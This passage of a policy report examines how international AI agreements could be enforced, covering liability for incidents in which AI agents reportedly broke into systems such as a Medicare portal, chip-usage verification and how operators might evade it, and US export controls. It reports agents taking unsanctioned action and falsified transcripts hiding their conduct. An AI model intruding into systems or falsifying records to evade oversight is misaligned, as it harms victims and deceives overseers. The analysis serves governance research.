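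Laws against computer intrusion usually require that a person intended the access, which makes it hard to prosecute a company whose agent broke in while doing an ordinary task. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the Medicare case raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The government asked its task force to examine whether existing law suits AI.

An agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to keep their agents out of other people's systems. Any unauthorised entry would then be a breach, regardless of intent. The developer's state of mind and any warnings it had ignored would still affect the penalty. Such a strict rule could penalise a developer for a failure that reasonable care would not have prevented, which might discourage it from testing dangerous abilities before release. A lower penalty for developers that report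 breaches promptly would reduce that risk.

### Whether any state was responsible

Investigators usually face much more resistance when a state carries out a cyber operation. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had entered many organisations through software made by SolarWinds. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, and Russia denied responsibility. To blame a state, investigators must connect the computers used in the attack to particular operators, and those operators to a government. Some of the evidence is often secret intelligence that other countries cannot check.

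OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack took about a day to establish after the alert of 19 July, because both companies wanted to know what had happened. A developer that had deliberately broken an agreement would have reasons to withhold its logs. A government could also use a company's agents to break into a foreign ministry's network and later call it a testing accident. The victim's records might look the same whether the intrusion was deliberate or accidental. An enforcement body would need the agents' instructions and the test settings to tell the difference, and the company and its government would probably hold both.

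Nothing published about the four cases in the table indicates that the American government directed the agents or adopted their acts as its own, so the intrusions would probably count as private conduct under the rules on state responsibility. The United States could still be at fault if it failed in a duty to take reasonable care over its developers, but no AI treaty yet defines such a duty.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, detected one further incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during one of the institute's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August.

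The institute is a state organ, so Britain would find it hard to dismiss the agents' behaviour as a private matter just because no official had wanted it. That does not establish that the behaviour broke an obligation to another country, and the institute said its investigation had found no harm. If a member government's own testing laboratory comes under investigation under a future agreement, that government should not control the inquiry.

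### Official responses up to December 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion on 24 September. He set up a task force, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, began helping with a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese complained about the delay directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

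Altman declined to attend the October hearing, and Kwon apologised on OpenAI's behalf. He said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI also said it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering. By late November the government was preparing to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

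The Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection inquiry applies a different test, so a company could be cleared of misleading consumers even if it failed to contain its agents.

American state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified transcripts that METR and Redwood later found make the deception easier to argue, but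 the catastrophic risk remains open to dispute.

Arnold and Llerena propose wider reporting duties with less paperwork at the start. If a full report would hinder containing an incident, the company would send a simple notice first and the details later. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had learned much the same lesson. With a two-day limit for such notices, Australia would have learned of the Medicare intrusion by 14 August instead of 10 September, but the intrusion would still have been eight weeks old.

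## Verifying how AI chips are used and who used them

A secret training run has no victim to report it, so the evidence has to come from the chips, the people who operate them or spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of collecting it. RAND, an American research institute, released the study as a working paper before peer review. The study draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

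### Declared and undeclared work

Under this scheme, developers and cloud companies would declare which large clusters (groups of chips working together) they own and what they ran on them. The enforcement body would then check that the developer did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden cluster.

A violator will try to evade whichever of these checks is weakest. If the body had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful developer would build a hidden cluster, and the chance of detection in the deterrence condition would be 20%. The checks the body needs also depend on the rule. A cap on how many chips a company may own would require only the search for hidden clusters, because it would not matter what the chips were doing.

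Auditors can check declared training by repeating parts of it. A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The auditors pick two neighbouring copies at random, redo the training between them on chips they trust, and compare the results. A developer might try to cheat by joining records from different runs. The errors would then appear only at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss, so the auditors would also need a test that needs little computation and can be run on every interval. Even honest results may not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

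To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, though smugglers would try to evade this tracking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Satellite images can help, but an underground or underwater data centre would be hard to spot.

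### The six layers

| Layer | What it observes | What it could reveal about a forbidden run | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed records of the code and data a chip runs | The model, code and data involved | Limited versions exist, probably hackable | The suspect owns the chips that produce the evidence |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips or servers | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Useless on encrypted data without the key |
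| Analog sensors | Power draw, heat or electromagnetic signals | Chips working harder or differently than declared | Early laboratory tests | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The run's existence and purpose | Usable soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | False declarations or unexplained projects | Usable soon | Some people lie well |
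| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, computer files and informants | Secret orders or hidden sites | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check it |

Each layer is meant to cover all four checks, with some help from devices such as cameras. Chip security features give the most detailed evidence. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a certificate for every result, recording the model and data that produced it. But in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after a chip is made, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

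Network taps are separate devices, so engineers can add some versions to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a tap on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The tap converts the passing data into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, and sends only the hash to the auditor. The operator keeps the original data. If the auditor later questions a hash, the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. With 3,200 random checks, the auditor would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

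No one has built the device yet, though its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make the results of a forbidden run hard to send out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive.

The three layers that rely on people depend on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose sending employees on regular visits to an office that the enforcement body controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. However, as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about any particular run.

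Some of the six layers could fail together, which would lower the combined chance of detecting a violation. Nobody has measured the real chances, but suppose for illustration that each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation. If all six were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.6^6, or 95%. But a developer that restricted the secret to a few loyal people could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the intelligence agencies' informants together. If those three layers always failed together, they would count as one, and the combined chance would fall to 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%.

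### Tests on real chips in 2026

Researchers have begun to test whether sensors can recognise training. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Software could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that chips' built-in readings are also enough to recognise training on nine types of chip. Those readings need no extra equipment, but an auditor has to trust that the operator has not altered them.

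Both methods learn from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that instead learned the patterns in a chip's current during permitted work, which was inference or idling, and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

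That rate is low for one chip, but 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An enforcement body could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, since a large run needs thousands of chips. This would work only if false alarms did not come in groups, for example when the operator updated its software.

An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm's threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the alarm completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still caught training that ran alone on the chip, so an auditor who tested it with ordinary training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would need to supervise the first recordings closely.

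The test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The operator did not adapt its tricks to the detector. Enforcing some rules would also require more than telling training from inference. If a treaty banned only large training runs, a power trace showing that a chip was training would not reveal the size of the whole run.

### Compute accounting

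Compute accounting measures how much work a declared cluster could have done and subtracts the work its operator declared. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium, while AI auditors would account for the chips' time:

unexplained operations = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation − declared operations

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful work. Chips often wait for data, so utilisation is always below 100%. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and runs for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. It could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or about 1.04 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. If the operator can prove that its declared work used 0.80 × 10^25 operations, the 40% estimate leaves 0.24 × 10^25 unexplained, which is almost a quarter of a threshold of 10^25 operations.

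Inefficient software might explain the gap. If the operator's software achieved only 31% utilisation, the declared work took the whole month and the operator hid nothing. An auditor who assumed 40% would mistake the gap for evidence of a violation.

The error can also favour a violator. Suppose the auditor assumes 31% and finds no gap, but the operator's engineers have quietly reached 50%. The cluster could have performed 1.30 × 10^25 operations, which leaves about 0.5 × 10^25 for secret work. Two such months would be enough for a run of 10^25 operations.

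Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly reach about 50% chip utilisation in training, but that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work. They suggest that auditors assume a high but achievable figure and help honest operators to reach it. That would leave less room for hidden work, though it might mean giving technical help to a competitor. Auditors could also compare power traces with the declared work, since a new technique that raised utilisation might change the trace.

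An operator could also try to close the gap by inflating its declaration, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice. Checking the declared work and accounting for the rest therefore depend on each other. The accounting also doesn't cover undeclared clusters.

### What could work now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install purpose-built devices in data centres and build a shared data centre that all sides had checked. The 2026 tests are early steps towards installing such devices, and they fit that timetable better than any claim that the technology is ready.

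Baker and colleagues count intelligence gathering as a full layer of verification, though they admit that its effectiveness is unclear. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues are less hopeful. They think spying and satellites can show roughly what another state is building, such as data centres and power supplies, but are of limited use for learning what its computers do. If they are right, an agreement would need the inspected state's cooperation from the start.

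Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away. A government that wanted to act quickly would therefore have to accept more visits and access than it might need to once better devices existed.

### The provider, the customer or a government

If auditors prove that a rented cluster carried out a forbidden training run, the cloud provider may have known about it, or the customer may have deceived the provider. A government may also have backed either of them.

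Baker and colleagues propose requiring providers and host governments to report violations, which would help show whether to suspect the customer, the provider or the government. Providers and host governments are better placed than foreign inspectors to notice a violation early. If a provider reported its customer, the customer would come under suspicion. A provider that failed to report a violation it should have noticed would come under suspicion itself, as would a government that stayed silent about a violation on its territory.

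This works when one customer rents one large cluster, but a developer could divide the work among shell companies. For example, eight shell companies could each rent 1,500 chips from a different provider, giving the developer control of 12,000 chips. If providers have to report only customers renting more than 2,000 chips, none of the eight would have anything to report. An investigator who treated a provider's silence as a sign of guilt would suspect eight innocent providers, and the developer's name would not appear in any of their contracts.

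Lowering the limit to 1,000 chips would catch these eight companies, but the developer could use sixteen companies with 750 chips each. The body would do better to collect the names and real owners of all customers above a low limit and add up the rentals itself. It could then look for shared directors or payments from the same bank account. Eight clusters training one model must also exchange data, so network taps might show heavy traffic between companies that claimed to be unrelated. False ownership papers would not hide that traffic, although the developer could reduce it by having the sites exchange updates less often.

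Even an honest cloud provider may not know what its customers are training. Cloud providers sell a service called Confidential Computing that hides a customer's data and programs from the provider. A duty to report should therefore cover what the provider can see, such as how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and who pays.

Reports can also be self-serving. A provider that hears about an investigation could rush to report its customer and claim to have done its duty, so the body should credit only reports that arrive before the investigation begins. A government could also blame a company to hide its own involvement.

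Under the rules on state responsibility, the company's run would not count as the government's own act just because the government stayed silent. The silence might show only that the government had failed to supervise the company.

### Responding when the evidence is unclear

Even good checks may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one cluster in a hundred hides a violation, and the checks catch 90% of violations but wrongly flag 5% of innocent clusters. Of 1,000 clusters, 10 hide a violation. The checks flag 9 of those, but they also flag about 50 of the 990 innocent clusters, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags a cluster, the chance that it hides a violation rises to about 77%. The first response to an alarm should therefore impose little burden, and more burdensome responses should wait for more evidence.

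Baker and colleagues list five responses, starting with a request for clarification. Past arms-control agreements set up permanent commissions to handle such requests. A false alarm at this stage takes some staff time. However, a guilty developer would learn from the request that it is under suspicion and have time to destroy records, so the international body should secure copies of them before asking.

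The second response is a focused investigation, in which the body examines more chips and interviews more people at the suspected site. An innocent developer loses working time and may have to stop some jobs. The risk of this disruption also gives developers a reason to keep good records.

The next step is more intrusive checks. An ordinary test might tell the auditors only whether the developer passed or failed, while a more intrusive one would reveal more detail and might eventually expose the developer's code. Revealing a trade secret by mistake could do lasting harm, because the auditors cannot unlearn it. The body can limit the damage by asking the developer's own staff to inspect the material before outsiders do.

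In an extreme case, the body could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the paper's figure for the H100, stopping 10,000 chips would cost about $480,000 a day, or $14.4 million over 30 days. Customers would also lose services, and competitors might pull ahead. A pause would not stop a run in a hidden cluster. According to the Oxford report, states probably couldn't verify even an agreement on detecting and handling AI emergencies today, and could only "maybe" do so in five years.

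The last option is a partial penalty, which would discourage a developer from dividing one violation into many doubtful ones. A developer that split a forbidden run evenly across ten gaps in its accounts would gain nothing if it paid a tenth of the full penalty for each. But an innocent developer whose readings showed ten such gaps by chance would also pay the full penalty. The body should at least check whether the gaps have a common innocent cause, such as inefficient software, and refund the money if they do.

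### Objections on secrecy, abuse and smaller runs

Developers would probably object first that inspectors could steal their models. The designs try to prevent this by releasing very little information, such as a hash or a pass-or-fail result. In a pilot project, Britain's AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run safety tests with Anthropic while protecting both sides' information. But a state trying to steal a model would attack such protections much harder than the participants in a pilot project would.

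Customers' privacy is harder to protect, because auditors can recheck past work only if someone has stored it. Under the network-tap design, the operator would have to keep the traffic, including people's conversations with chatbots, for as long as the agreement required. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep such data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing only a small sample, or deleting the data after a few days if nothing looks wrong. Early deletion would suit routine checks, but would prevent investigators from following up a tip that arrived months later.

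States could also use the equipment against their rivals. A sensor could hide a spying device, and chips that refuse unapproved work would let whoever controls the approvals shut down a rival's AI industry. The proposed safeguards are open designs, dismantling randomly chosen devices, and a rule that several parties must agree before anyone can shut down a chip. States could also choose a system that shows the auditor every approval but gives it no power to refuse one.

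Declaring where data centres are could help an enemy to bomb them. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which most states that host data centres do not have. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites gives those states a reason to hesitate before declaring where their data centres are.

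The hardest objection to answer is that dangerous models may soon need fewer chips. Baker and colleagues exclude small clusters from monitoring because including them would intrude on ordinary computer owners, since 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. They accept that no fixed limit can prevent violations forever, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do.

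Harack and colleagues assume instead that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement must cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and an outside link that is fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow to exchange training updates. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would have to visit every site and keep checking that nobody had added another cable.

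## Export controls on chips and models as a sanction

A state that supplies chips can stop selling them without anyone's permission, whereas inspectors can monitor chips only where a government lets them in. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it used the same body of law to cut off access to two finished AI models. Although neither step enforced an international agreement, both give a fair idea of how such a sanction would affect a developer and who else it would hurt.

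### Why a few states can cut the supply

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that the chip doesn't sit idle. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japanese and American companies supply most of the other factory equipment.

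The United States can cut off much of the chip supply chain on its own. Its foreign direct product rules extend American export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip that TSMC ships from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer can need a licence from Washington. This power is useful against an American developer only if Washington wants to use it.

A ban on chips would not stop a training run already under way, because the developer keeps the chips it has. A ban on chip-making machines takes years to have its full effect, although existing machines need parts and engineers from their makers. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access within hours.

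### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to send China the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The chip rule applied only to chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the data-exchange test a year later, so both chips needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for China, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for it as well.

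The United States needed allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its export controls in July 2023, and in September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's best machines of the previous generation. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily before the Dutch rule took full effect and kept buying the older machines that remained legal. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about a quarter in 2023 to more than a third in 2024.

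In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended chip controls to most of the world and controlled the weights of some advanced models for the first time. The Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began judging licence applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

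The January rule covers chips below 21,000 on a scale called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For an H100 or H200 working on 8-bit numbers,

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on such a customer. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about a year to reach 10^25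 FLOP, so a customer would exceed the limit well before it had enough chips to finish a very large run quickly.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Even host states that have no agreement with Washington therefore have a reason to police their data centres.

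### Naming a company on the Entity List

The United States can single out a company by putting it on the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send the company goods or technology covered by American export law then needs a licence, and officials usually start from a presumption that they will refuse it. A committee from several government departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The company gets no hearing before it is listed, though it can ask for removal later.

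The committee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk to American security or foreign policy, whereas the OPCW's investigators in Syria had to connect a suspect to a particular attack. A risk-based standard lets a government act before harm occurs, but a company would struggle to disprove a prediction about its own conduct.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. The department said they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research, but it published no evidence. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

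The listing ended Zhipu's legal access to American goods in general, from servers to software. Zhipu had been unable to buy the best Nvidia chips legally since 2022, so the listing probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a developer in an unrestricted country. In July 2025 Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a language model whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. Image models usually need much less computation than the largest language models, so this does not show that Huawei's chips could have replaced Nvidia's for all of Zhipu's work. Zhipu also limited new subscriptions to its coding service that month because it was short of computing power.

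The listing did not stop Zhipu. The shortage is harder to interpret, since either the country-wide controls or growing demand could have caused it.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relied heavily on press investigations and traders' accounts. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts and company filings to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip sold for $60,000, that would be nearly 17,000 chips, or about 67,000 a year at that rate.

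Even the think tank's lowest figure, 10,000 chips, matters for a treaty, because one developer that gathered them all could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

Prosecutors have brought several large cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. According to the indictment, they used dummy servers to fool auditors. To detect such dummies, inspectors counting chips under a treaty would have to check that the machines work.

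The United States was slow to sanction Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. American officials began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the government did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later.

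BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies would divert chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that owns one of the seven, denies that its subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

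The listing may also have a gap. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noticed that BIS had left out a designation that extends an Entity List entry to more foreign-made goods, and argued that Megaspeed could still get Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputed this for the most advanced chips, because a separate worldwide rule already covers them.

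BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and at least mid-July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count that S&P Global (2026) cited. The gap began around the time of a trade truce with China, which may explain it. An international body could not rely on a member's export controls if that member was also using them as leverage in negotiations.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

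On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a few approved partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required a licence to export the models or give them to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order also covered the company's foreign employees.

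Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, including American users, whom the order did not target. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic had for some time refused to sell to companies with majority owners in countries such as China. A company can document who owns it, but Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, and it had not checked their passports. Checking every user's nationality would require large numbers of people to hand over identity documents, so a cut-off by customer or location would usually be easier to prepare. An agreement that relied on orders to cut off access would need developers to prepare and test in advance ways of cutting off one country or customer.

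The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

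Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and that such a letter did not need approval from other departments. This helped the government act quickly, but it also meant no other department had to check the evidence. Four members of Congress asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

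Lutnick had set no end date for the controls. On 26 June he let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

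### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence because goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS had often sent these notices, known as "is informed" letters, about chips, but never to restrict a finished model.

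The second ground fits the order poorly, since a rule about certain countries' spies does not obviously justify a ban on Canadians. It is also unclear whether a user who types a question and receives an answer has imported anything. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

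The government could answer that access to a model gradually gives away its technology, because rivals can train their own models on its replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument because export law does not treat showing a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the overall legal framework plausible but thought it far from clear that the framework covered ordinary use of a model.

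An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. If a treaty relied on home states to suspend models, each state would need a law that clearly allowed suspension. Otherwise, the developer could win in court after the other members had already acted.

### Users and governments abroad

The suspension came without warning, and foreign users could do nothing to satisfy the American government. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Gillies and Ma, 2026). Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they were dependent but had "never really felt" it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for more European digital autonomy.

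Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. More than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on 30 June.

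### Who paid for the controls

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025, mostly for H20 chips and components that it could no longer sell as planned. In October 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia could bear the loss because demand elsewhere was strong. ASML predicted in January 2024 that the newest Dutch and American controls would affect 10% to 15% of its Chinese sales, but its total sales to China grew that year.

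China has retaliated against American chip controls by restricting mineral exports. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which are needed for some chips and sensors. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after a new round of American chip controls.

The largest exchange began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones, under its Affiliates Rule. Ten days later China announced wide new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, which applied to buyers in every country, including those that had no part in the American rule. The two governments suspended their measures for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November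 10*. The American suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

A listed developer can therefore still work through a subsidiary until officials find the subsidiary and list it by name. China's retaliation helped keep that gap open.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands that the American Affiliates Rule would have covered. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that a shortage of very cheap chips might force them to stop production. Neither the carmakers nor most of their governments had chosen the American rule or the Dutch intervention. Compensation for such losses would require an agreement among the states imposing the sanction.

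### Whether controls slow the target or help its suppliers

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while analysts thought Nvidia had sold about a million H20s in China in 2024. If those figures are roughly right, Chinese factories could not quickly replace the chips that American export controls could block. However, Kessler was defending his own agency's policy, and outside estimates of Huawei's output vary.

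DeepSeek also provides evidence against the effectiveness of chip controls. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and the model came close to leading American models when it was released in December 2024. This may reflect a badly drawn limit more than a weakness of chip denial in general, but a treaty's limits could be badly drawn too.

Huang argues that controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. In August 2023, Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose main chip came from an advanced Chinese production line, and in May 2024 China created a chip investment fund worth about $47 billion. China created its first such fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, so it would have tried to replace foreign chips anyway. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers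 customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

To enforce an agreement, a chip embargo imposed for one violation has to hurt the developer within months. China's chip shortage suggests that it could if the developer needed to expand. But the next embargo would be weaker if the developer's country had built its own chip suppliers in the meantime. A short embargo on one developer, with clear conditions for ending it, would give that country less reason to build them than an open-ended ban on all its companies.

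The June order raised the same problem for models. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reported that investors had warned the freeze was giving Chinese open-source developers a chance to catch up.

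## A draft agreement led by the United States and China

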